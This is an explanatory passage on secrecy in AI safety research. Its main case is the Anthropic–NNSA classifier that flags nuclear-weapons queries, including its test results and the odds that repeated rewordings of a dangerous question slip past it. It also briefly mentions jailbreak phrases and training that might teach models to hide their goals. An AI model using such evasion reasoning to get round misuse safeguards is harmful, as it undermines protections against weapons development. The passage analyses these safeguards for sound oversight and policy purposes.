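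Much AI safety research lacks the features that made secrecy reasonable here. If a researcher finds a phrase that makes one company's model ignore its safeguards, the researcher can tell the company, wait for a fix and then publish. This is close to the cryptography case. But if the researcher finds that a common training method teaches models to hide their goals, every developer who uses the method needs to know. There may be no replacement yet, and finding one will probably take many people who understand the problem.

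### A classifier for questions about nuclear weapons

Governments and companies can also keep part of a project secret and publish the rest. The best-known example in AI safety is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. This software reads conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, and flags those that seem to be about making a nuclear weapon.

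The two organisations each had information they could not hand over. The NNSA knows which technical details would help a bomb-maker, and much of that is classified. Anthropic had its users' conversations, which it did not want to give to a government agency. They got round the problem in stages:

1. NNSA specialists spent about a year questioning Claude models in a secure setting, to learn what the models could reveal.
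2. They drew up a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it so that Anthropic's engineers could use it.
3. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and wrote hundreds of artificial queries to test it, instead of using real conversations.
4. The NNSA reviewed the results, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier.

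Anthropic announced the project in August 2025. It published the general method and the main results but not the list of warning signs, and the weapons knowledge behind the list stayed secret. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the queries about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of about 96%. By then Anthropic was already running it on real conversations, where it raised some false alarms, for example when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together helped identify these false alarms.

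The results are good but less precise than they look. Suppose the test included 100 harmless queries. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of such queries would still get through all 100 without a mistake about one time in 20, because

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the test could not rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. Over a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, that would be up to 30,000 false alarms.

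If each rewording of a dangerous question has an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tries 20 versions has about a two in three chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.948²⁰ ≈ 0.66). But the classifier would flag most of the other versions, and Anthropic could then investigate the account. The classifier is therefore more useful for catching persistent users than for stopping a single question.

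Outsiders can't repeat the test of the classifier because they have neither the list of warning signs nor the queries. A critic who suspects that the list misses an important route to a bomb can't check, and the NNSA would have good reason not to discuss it in public. Anthropic and the NNSA both designed the classifier and judged how well it worked. A second group of cleared specialists could write their own queries and publish only the score, which would give the public more evidence without revealing anything dangerous.

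Anthropic offered to share its approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This was possible because people without clearances could still use the list, and it reduced one of the main drawbacks of secrecy. Companies in countries that the United States doesn't trust would presumably still lack access to the approach.

The project worked partly because the secret was small and easy to separate from everything else. Engineers didn't need to understand how a bomb works to build the filter. The filter is a safeguard against misuse by people. It didn't require any new theory of how models behave, and it would not show whether Claude had goals of its own.

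### Dividing other projects

Fundamental research is harder to divide in this way. If a team doesn't know what causes a model to deceive, it can't predict which part of the explanation will be sensitive. Several arrangements could still keep most of the work open.

| Arrangement | What stays secret | What becomes public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff test an open method on secret data | The data and individual failures | The method and an overall score | The inventors may not learn why it failed |
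| Researchers report a flaw and delay publication | The details, until a set date | The flaw's existence, then the details | Someone else may find it first |
| Independent testers examine an unreleased model | The company's confidential information | A report on the findings | The company may control access and timing |
| Cleared outsiders review a secret programme | Most of the research | Their conclusions and recommendations | The reviewers are few and see only what they are shown |

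Anthropic says that outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the nonprofit evaluator METR, have already tested its models. CAISI's reports could have provided a public version of such testing with the dangerous details removed, but the government stopped them.

A publication delay with no end date can become permanent, as it nearly did for the inventors of public-key cryptography at GCHQ. A rule could require an agency to publish a finding after, say, two years unless a senior official signs a reason for withholding it. The agency could disclose how many findings it withholds even if the reasons are secret, and Congress could ask about a sudden rise. Researchers could also insist on contracts that let a sponsor remove specified technical details from a paper but not suppress the fact that a safety method failed.
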